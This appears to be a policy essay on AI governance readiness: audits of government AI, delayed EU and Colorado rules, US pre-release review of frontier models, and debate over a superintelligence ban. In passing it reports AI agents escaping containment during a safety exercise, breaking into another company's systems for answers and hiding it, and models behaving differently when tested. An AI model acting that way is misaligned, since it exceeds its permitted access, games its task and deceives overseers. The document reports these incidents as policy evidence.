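|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 100 out of 100 for policy capacity (Oxford Insights) | 70% of the 87 bodies that responded called skills a barrier to using AI |
| Australia | 100 out of 100 for policy capacity (Oxford Insights) | The tax office had not completed ethics assessments for 74% of the AI models it was using |
| Netherlands | Among the four highest scores (IMF) | Public bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of their 433 AI systems, and only 5% were in the public register |
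| United States | Among the four highest scores (IMF) | 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate lists of their AI uses |

The audits date from 2023 to early 2025, and these agencies may have improved since. The audits don't show that the four countries are worse prepared than others, because many governments have never had such an audit. Having an auditor who can publish embarrassing findings is itself a sign of readiness. But the Dutch result is discouraging because it came more than three years after the childcare benefits affair brought down the government. Officials can't fix or withdraw a system they don't know exists, and some of the highest-ranked governments did not have a reliable list of their systems.

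### The EU's postponed rules

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, were due to apply in areas such as recruitment from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as toys, the requirements will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

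The legislators explained that the technical standards were late and national authorities were not in place. The EU had created the legal power but not the staff or means of enforcement. The problem had been visible for a year. Euronews (2025) quoted Hanane Taidi, who leads an association of testing companies, as saying that many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. Until they did, they could not approve the companies that check high-risk systems. Her association's members earn money from these checks, but the EU's explanation confirms the delay.

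The postponement was defensible because companies would otherwise have faced duties with no agreed way to show they had met them. However, some of its effects will last well beyond 2027. The Act exempts systems already on the market until their makers significantly change the design, and the Omnibus makes clear that one lawful sale exempts every later copy of the same model.

Suppose a company first sells a CV-sorting program in November 2027. It can sell that program to employers in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a rival that launches an identical program in January 2028 must comply immediately. The first company also has a reason to avoid redesigning its program, even if the change would make it fairer to applicants. For systems for public authorities, however, the Act as adopted in 2024 set a compliance deadline of August 2030.

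The EU can act faster when the task is simpler. The same law bans AI systems designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban applies from December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. It also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. Regulators will have to decide which safeguards are adequate, but they can start without a network of certified testing companies.

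How quickly regulators act will also depend on the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. When national authorities ask it to act against such a system, it has up to four months to tell them whether it will. By comparison, after Waymo's cars entered a construction closure, California's Department of Motor Vehicles took six days to bar the company from freeways. The AI Office may often respond before the deadline, but four months is a long time to leave a harmful fault in software that millions of people use.

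### Colorado's two AI laws

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The following month, the governor signed a replacement that applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cautioned at the time that xAI's lawsuit might delay the replacement too.

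Colorado's new law is narrower, but in some respects it protects people better than California's rules, which start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. Colorado's law covers even software that only guides or assists a decision, if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company therefore can't avoid the law by adding a qualified human reviewer, which would exempt it from California's rules. The law also applies to companies of any size and covers insurance and public benefits.

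After refusing someone a loan or a job, for example, a company must explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can ask how to correct wrong data but can't demand a correction to a score or prediction. The law mainly requires companies to notify people, whereas its predecessor aimed to prevent discrimination. An applicant may now learn that software contributed to a refusal even if no one has tested that software for bias, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

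The legislature attached funding to the act (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), but the detailed rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to follow them. The attorney general's office had promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that the promise is not binding and that "egregious" is undefined.

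The Chamber wants at least another year, which would benefit its members. But its complaint about the promise is fair, and consumers could make it too, because careless violations may go unpunished for as long as the attorney general chooses. If the new law starts on time, Colorado will have taken 32 months to put any version of its protections into effect.

### Early access to the most powerful models

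The US government acted much faster on advanced models, but without published rules. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a review in four steps:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities.
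2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The developer's participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer than that.

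Ten days later, before this system existed, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, the publicly available version. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the measure a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users and restored them on 1 July. For 19 days, any organisation that depended on them had to use a fallback or go without.

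On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. The think tank politically opposes the administration but concedes the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its central point is convincing because OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional two weeks after a competitor had lost its best products. But one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch don't establish how the government will treat every later model.

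Before the government intervened, Just Security had argued that courts would block any mandatory permit scheme that lacked a plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department avoided this problem by using export law that Congress had already passed. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, which makes them hard to challenge. The government therefore had the legal power to remove a model quickly, but no power designed for deciding when a model is safe enough to release.

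This power is also much less useful against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic could switch off Fable because it ran on computers the company controlled, but no developer can recall copies already on other people's machines. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. It would probably need a new statute that gives an agency clear authority, and the statute would have to survive free-speech objections.

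Staff and money are further weaknesses. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts it needed. Khan may be an unsympathetic judge, having served the previous administration, but the order itself directed officials to expand the recruitment of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, the same deadline it set for the benchmark and framework. It provided no new money, and directed the budget office to look for existing grants that could help applicants developing AI to detect software vulnerabilities.

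### A seven-page secret

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in the document, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request.

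On 30 October the government refused that as well. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* first reported the refusal in early November. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the letter. One record is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The legal grounds include exemptions for classified information and internal deliberations.

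There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because publishing them could help criminals and would let developers train models to pass. That reason doesn't apply to who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can contest it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article by the same writer as the Center for American Progress piece, lists some of what remained unknown in October: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether the government held Anthropic and OpenAI to the same standard, or whether it followed any standard.

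### Rules that last one year

Smaller bodies can sometimes adapt within months. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its new rules, described in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under their authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

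The conference still received 1,665 submissions, roughly twice as many as in previous years. The new rules may have prevented a larger increase, but nobody can tell from that number. The videos will be a better test if reviewers can use them to identify authors who don't understand their own proofs.

STOC could act quickly because it needed no legislation, and researchers who dislike its rules can submit to another conference. Someone who depends on a state benefit has no such choice, so a government rightly has to consult more widely before changing the rules. But a legislature could copy the STOC committee's decision to introduce its policy as an experiment for a single edition. A law can include an expiry date, so that it lapses unless legislators review the results and renew it.

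### The gap argument

These cases support a common argument for strengthening institutions before the dispute over AGI is settled:

1. Companies claim that AI has certain capabilities, including AGI, before anyone has proved it by an agreed test.
2. Public institutions are not ready to govern some of the automated systems already in use.
3. Governments should therefore build up those institutions now, without waiting to find out whether the claims are true.

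The first premise is right about the declarations of AGI in September, which came without a definition or a test, but it is less accurate about AI in general. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and most forecasters have recently underestimated AI.

The conclusion depends only on the second premise, which doesn't involve AGI. Even if every claim of AGI were false and nobody built it this century, the Dutch government would still have had hundreds of AI systems whose risks it had not assessed. Applicants in Colorado would still have waited 32 months for a law to protect them, and people who owed nothing would still have received Robodebt demands for money. If some of the claims are true, governments need the same staff, information and fallbacks, only sooner. A tax office can list the AI systems it uses without knowing what AI will become, although some policies, such as proposals to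 ban superintelligence, do depend on that.

Critics reply that early legislation can make mistakes hard to undo. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a token human reviewer. That wording comes from a 1995 EU law and has lasted 31 years. More recently, according to the EU, the AI Act's definition of a safety component risked classing too many systems as high-risk, and legislators narrowed it in the Omnibus. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers most of the Omnibus's other changes cosmetic. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has gained time without fixing this.

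The reply is a good reason to be careful with detailed rules about how companies must design AI, and to give such rules an expiry date. But delay can also entrench mistakes, as exempting a CV-sorting program sold before December 2027 would. The reply is also a weak argument against most parts of readiness. Hiring engineers, listing the systems in use and keeping a manual process for paying benefits do not commit a government to any theory of what AI will become. These measures cost money, but the government can cut the spending later if the systems turn out to need less supervision.

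## Whether policy should depend on AGI

Some policies make sense only if AGI, or something beyond it, is possible and fairly near. Examples are a ban on superintelligence and a national programme to build AGI before a rival does. Hiring engineers and listing the systems in use do not depend on AGI in this way.

### The case against planning around AGI

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in AI Snake Oil that a company's declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event". Businesses, regulators and safety researchers should carry on the next day as they would have done without it. Their argument has this form:

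1. Governments should base policy on what AI does, or is likely to do, when people use it.
2. A declaration of AGI is poor evidence about that.
3. Governments that treat AGI as a milestone anyway will waste money and adopt the wrong rules.
4. Policy should therefore not depend on AGI.

They support the second premise by comparing AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, an explosion, and the bomb affected the war within weeks. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan think no single level of ability marks AGI's arrival, and its economic effects depend on diffusion, which they expect to take decades. People could therefore identify AGI only in retrospect. They think a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would be misguided because its managers couldn't tell when they had succeeded or how much more to spend. They also think that American export controls on chips delay China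 by a few months at most, which matters little if the benefits take decades to spread.

The second premise fits Greg Brockman's September statement well, because the statement didn't define AGI. A company can also announce a specific ability, as Anthropic did in April when it described how good Mythos was at hacking. Governments had reason to respond to that ability whether or not anyone called the model AGI.

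The argument is less convincing for research inside AI companies, where AI could bring change without first being widely adopted. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement and want early-warning systems for it. They point out that definitions of AGI don't help here, because a company could have AGI without self-improving AI, or self-improving AI without AGI.

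Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, went further in 2025, arguing in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that AGI is a myth. In his view, the myth depends on several mistakes, such as assuming that machines will form their own goals and that superior intelligence brings physical power. He would leave AI governance to the bodies that already govern each field, such as medical regulators and the courts that hear copyright disputes.

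In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Jon Lindsay (2025), an international security scholar also at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He thinks machines can observe and act but can't supply judgement, because they don't care about anything. He also distrusts the motives of people who promote AGI, because defence contractors benefit from fear of a Chinese victory and large AI companies benefit from safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Meanwhile, he thinks, armies neglect ordinary problems, such as officers who overestimate their software or lose the habit of analysing things themselves.

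Lindsay's list of military problems is useful even to someone who rejects his forecast. The forecast is hard to accept because the experts on the LEAP panel gave roughly a one-in-five chance of a demanding form of AGI by 2039, and because a machine can do a task better than a person without caring about it. He also sets a high standard by requiring a single system to exceed people in every area.

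### The case for acting before AGI exists

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, draws the opposite conclusion. His argument in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* can be set out like this:

1. Companies are racing to build AGI with little outside control, and may succeed before society can adapt.
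2. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably obey people or care about them.
3. If somebody did control one, rival powers would see it as a threat to their existence and might attack.
4. These harms would be difficult or impossible to reverse.
5. Governments must therefore stop companies from building AGI on the present path.

For the third premise, Aguirre considers four ways the race could end. The racers could stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to. One could win and prevent the others from continuing. They could destroy each other's ability to race. Or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre thinks that the prospect of one racer winning would provoke an attack before anyone won, and that several reaching superintelligence together would end either in war or with AI in control, which leaves only stopping.

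Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that any country could keep a decisive lead, because knowledge of how to build models spreads between countries within months. But Aguirre thinks a government might attack if it merely *believed* that a rival was about to gain decisive power. His argument also helps his opponents, because if belief is enough to start a war, exaggerated talk of AGI is dangerous in itself.

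The second premise has the best evidence, and some of it comes from systems already in use or under test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. A government can act on an incident like this without deciding whether the agents were AGI.

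### Writing a ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders cited the Hugging Face break-in when he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the same day that Brockman welcomed the AGI era. The bill, which they introduced on 23 September, would ban superintelligence permanently, pause work on advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the rules for resuming that work. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released with the announcement, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

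With penalties like these, people need to know exactly what the law forbids. The sponsors have used several tests:

| Where the test appears | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so | This is close to AGI, and some people think that current models qualify |
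| Bill, first definition | AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks | It leaves open which people and which tasks |
| Bill, second definition | AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Nobody can safely test the whole ability |
| Bill, "precursor" traits | AI with any one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Some current models may have one |
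| Bill, pause | Systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations | It measures computing rather than ability |

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the two definitions in the bill and the training threshold. The change from "match or exceed" to beating people matters because the earlier wording would have applied the ban to AGI itself, and everyone who thinks AGI has arrived would have had to conclude that OpenAI was selling an illegal product.

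The proposed ban's precursor traits raise the problem again. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among them a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes another, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits would be a crime, whether the violation was intentional or reckless.

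Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the sponsors have described today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, two capabilities on the list. By that account, the leading laboratories would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. A defender could reply that "automate" means doing the whole job, and that people still contributed to most of Google's code changes. Both readings are plausible, and that ambiguity is a serious defect in a criminal law.

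In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. It would be shorter but no easier to write, because the present bill uses the term once and never defines it. If Congress banned any AI that doubled the pace of a company's research, whether Anthropic had broken the law would depend on the method of calculation. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from below a doubling to above it, and METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI. A workable statute would have to specify the test, who runs it, and the score that triggers the ban, and give the developer a way to contest the result.

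The bill has some support inside AI companies, and not all of their critics fully back it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, though it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns about the risks the bill addresses, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objected that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower prices. Casar answered this kind of concern by pointing out that the bill would not pause all AI.

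The bill would bind only companies under American law, so it also directs the government to seek international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft of one, which would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people have worked out how to make it safe. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports a similar proposal for a national ban in Britain. The campaign group ControlAI says it is also working with legislators in other countries.

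### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects, which is a problem for both sides of this dispute. In *The Social Control of Technology* he recalled that a British royal commission in the early years of motoring thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Strict rules about dust would have done nothing about traffic deaths, air pollution or suburbs that people can't live in without a car, and by the time those effects were obvious, cities had grown around the car.

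People who oppose early rules for AGI worry that the rules will target the wrong problems, as early concerns about cars focused on dust. Aguirre worries about waiting until society depends on AGI, as suburbs came to depend on cars. In Collingridge's account, changing an established technology is expensive, but society survives and can still do it. Aguirre also favors acting early because people could not correct the mistake if they permanently lost control of AI.

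Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem, and instead advised choosing options that are cheap to monitor and reverse. LawAI, a legal research institute, has a similar idea it calls "radical optionality", meaning policies that keep a government's choices open while the future of AI is uncertain. This advice is easier to apply to a regulator's budget than to a ban. A legislature can repeal a ban, but by then the researchers may have moved abroad. Allowing development isn't always reversible either, because no one can recall an open-weight model.

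### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a measure costs 1 billion dollars and prevents a loss of 20 billion dollars, but only if AGI is near. If $p$ is the probability that AGI is near, the expected benefit is $20p$ billion dollars. The measure breaks even when $20p = 1$, so $p$ is 5%. A government could therefore think AGI is probably far off and still have good reason to pay for the measure, just as most people who insure a house don't expect a fire.

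The example assumes that the measure always works and that 1 is its full cost. If it costs $C$ in total, works with probability $e$ and prevents a loss of $L$, the break-even probability is:

$$p^* = \frac{C}{eL}$$

| Assumptions | Total cost | Chance it works | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 100% | 20 | 5% |
| Hidden costs, such as delayed medicines | 3 | 100% | 20 | 15% |
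| Doubtful effectiveness | 1 | 25% | 20 | 20% |
| Both problems | 3 | 25% | 20 | 60% |
| Both problems, but the loss is permanent and ten times as large | 3 | 25% | 200 | 6% |
| Original example, but the measure saves 0.8 even without AGI | 0.2 | 100% | 20 | 1% |

Someone who puts the probability of AGI at 20% would accept the original measure and reject the version with both problems. The two sides can therefore agree on the probability of AGI and still disagree about a ban, because they differ on its drawbacks and on whether it would work.

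AGI could also arrive without causing the loss. If it caused the loss in only one case out of ten, a 20% chance of AGI would mean a 2% chance of the loss, and even the original measure would fail. People who cite a date for AGI in support of a policy often leave out the probability that AGI would cause the loss.

Irreversible harm has the largest effect in the table. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public should assess risks, sums up the principle that the greater the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. But if the possible loss is large enough, the formula would justify almost any measure at almost any probability.

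But a measure can also make the disaster more likely. A pause in one country, for example, might let a less careful developer in another take the lead. If a measure is as likely to cause the loss as to prevent it, $e$ is zero, and the size of the loss can't justify the measure. Supporters of a ban therefore need evidence both that superintelligence is dangerous and that a ban would reduce the danger.

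A government can also wait for better evidence. For the original measure with $p$ at 20%, acting now gives an expected net benefit of $0.2 \times 20 - 1 = 3$. If the government waits for a warning and adopts the measure only when AGI turns out to be near, the expected net benefit is $0.2 \times (20w - 1)$, where $w$ is the chance that the measure will still work by then. The two are equal when $w$ is 80%, so waiting is better only if $w$ is higher. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would reduce the expected benefit of waiting.

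### Rules that depend on measured abilities

A third position tries to avoid betting on a date:

1. Nobody can say with confidence whether AGI is near.
2. Some measures are worth having in either case, such as technical staff, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
3. Stricter measures are worth their cost only if AI gains particular dangerous abilities, and testers can often detect these.
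4. Governments should therefore adopt the generally useful measures now, and write the stricter rules so that they take effect when tests find those abilities.

Anthropic used a rule of this kind in May 2025. Its policy required stronger security for a model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The company couldn't establish that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. A statute would need to specify in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, because a company under more commercial pressure might decide not to apply them.

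Computing power is easier to measure than ability. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, so a regulator can act before the model exists. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, though the developer may argue that it doesn't. The Sanders bill uses the same figure. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, from 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so the threshold already covers a model far weaker than the best ones today. As training methods improve, a dangerous model might also fall below it.

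The result of an ability test depends on how testers run the model. If a law had restricted any system that scored 90% or more on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have been restricted with the provider adapter but not with the standard harness. Regulators would therefore have to test the most capable setup that users could reasonably put together. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and this is more than a theoretical worry because OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor.

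Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed gathering evidence before settling the rules. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the results, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. The text also raises the possibility of measures as drastic as nationalisation if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". That phrase sets no measurable threshold, so two officials with the same test results could disagree about whether the condition had been met.

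### The joint essay

Kapoor and Narayanan published their account in 2025, the same year as the opposing *AI 2027*. Later that year they wrote an essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them had tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future.

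They agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with people's values, so people should treat any AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. In their view, companies should disclose their safety measures and allow independent audits, and governments should hire enough experts to follow what the companies are doing. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous.

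None of these recommendations depends on a date for AGI, but they don't settle the dispute over a ban. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* expect other controls to fail against superhuman AI unless someone solves alignment, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan trust those controls more. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasters' AI Futures Project, also rejects the idea that governments can set a risk aside because it is "speculative" or not yet immediate.

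The essay's predictions are about "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people, and faster and more cheaply.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3 | Largely on course, and ahead of schedule on ARC-AGI-3 |
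| Until strong AGI, AI will not work autonomously for long periods | Doubtful, since the best models finish about half of software tasks that take a person a work week |
| Until strong AGI, automating parts of AI research will not speed it up dramatically | Uncertain, given METR's range of estimates for Anthropic |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | Open |
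| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | On course so far |
| In early 2029, AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Probably wrong already, if mathematics counts as science |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but the forecasters have become much less confident |

Scores on some older tests still leave room for improvement. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines that the essay names. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is the clearest evidence against the prediction about science. People chose the problem, so it is debatable whether it was solved "independently", but the authors would hardly have expected such a result in 2026.

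The last row matters most for policy. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote the essay, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance of something similar before 2028. Kapoor and Narayanan had expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The two camps found common ground partly because they expected the next few years to look much the same, an expectation they no longer share.

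This has made their advice about secrecy more important. They wanted information about abilities and safety incidents to flow quickly from companies to the public. METR's study of Anthropic was a step in that direction, despite the company's redactions.

### Does AGI distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics of AGI talk often make this distraction argument, which has three steps:

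1. Talk of AGI and superintelligence attracts public attention, money and expert staff.
2. These are limited, so less remains for present harms, such as biased or faulty automated decisions.
3. Talk of AGI therefore makes present harms worse.

Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, describes how participants in policy meetings might discuss laws to stop AGI from controlling society, which everyone can support, and avoid the more divisive question of how much control AI companies already have. Salvaggio adds that people who believe superhuman AI is a few years away may trust today's fragile systems with work they can't do. This is a plausible way for AGI talk to cause harm directly, but the essay is based on personal experience of such meetings and doesn't measure how often it happens.

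Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which concerned people much more than catastrophe did.

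News coverage gives little support to the first step of the distraction argument. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news media in 27 countries and found that their reporting on AI dealt mostly with harms already happening and only a little with existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and judges the argument largely unsupported. Attention to present harms had not fallen as discussion of existential risk grew, and in some cases had risen too. It might have risen more without that discussion, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

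These studies measure what people worry about and read, but the argument is also about budgets and staff. For that reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, describes the question as still contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

At least one institution has made such a trade. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change did displace work on bias, but it is poor evidence that concern about AGI caused the shift, because criminals can use today's models for all of those purposes. To test the argument properly, researchers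 would have to track regulators' budgets and staff over several years and see whether work on present harms shrank when work on advanced AI grew.

Many measures serve both purposes. An engineer who can test a supplier's claims is useful to a benefits office and to a body that examines advanced models. Incident reports would help with faulty benefits software and with escaped AI agents.

The overlap is limited. Secretly testing whether a model can hack does nothing for a parent whom software has wrongly flagged for fraud, and a public register of welfare algorithms won't stop a laboratory from losing control of its models. An engineer also can't work on both kinds of problem at once. If a government staffs its tests of advanced AI by moving people away from audits of benefit systems, the critics will be right in that case.
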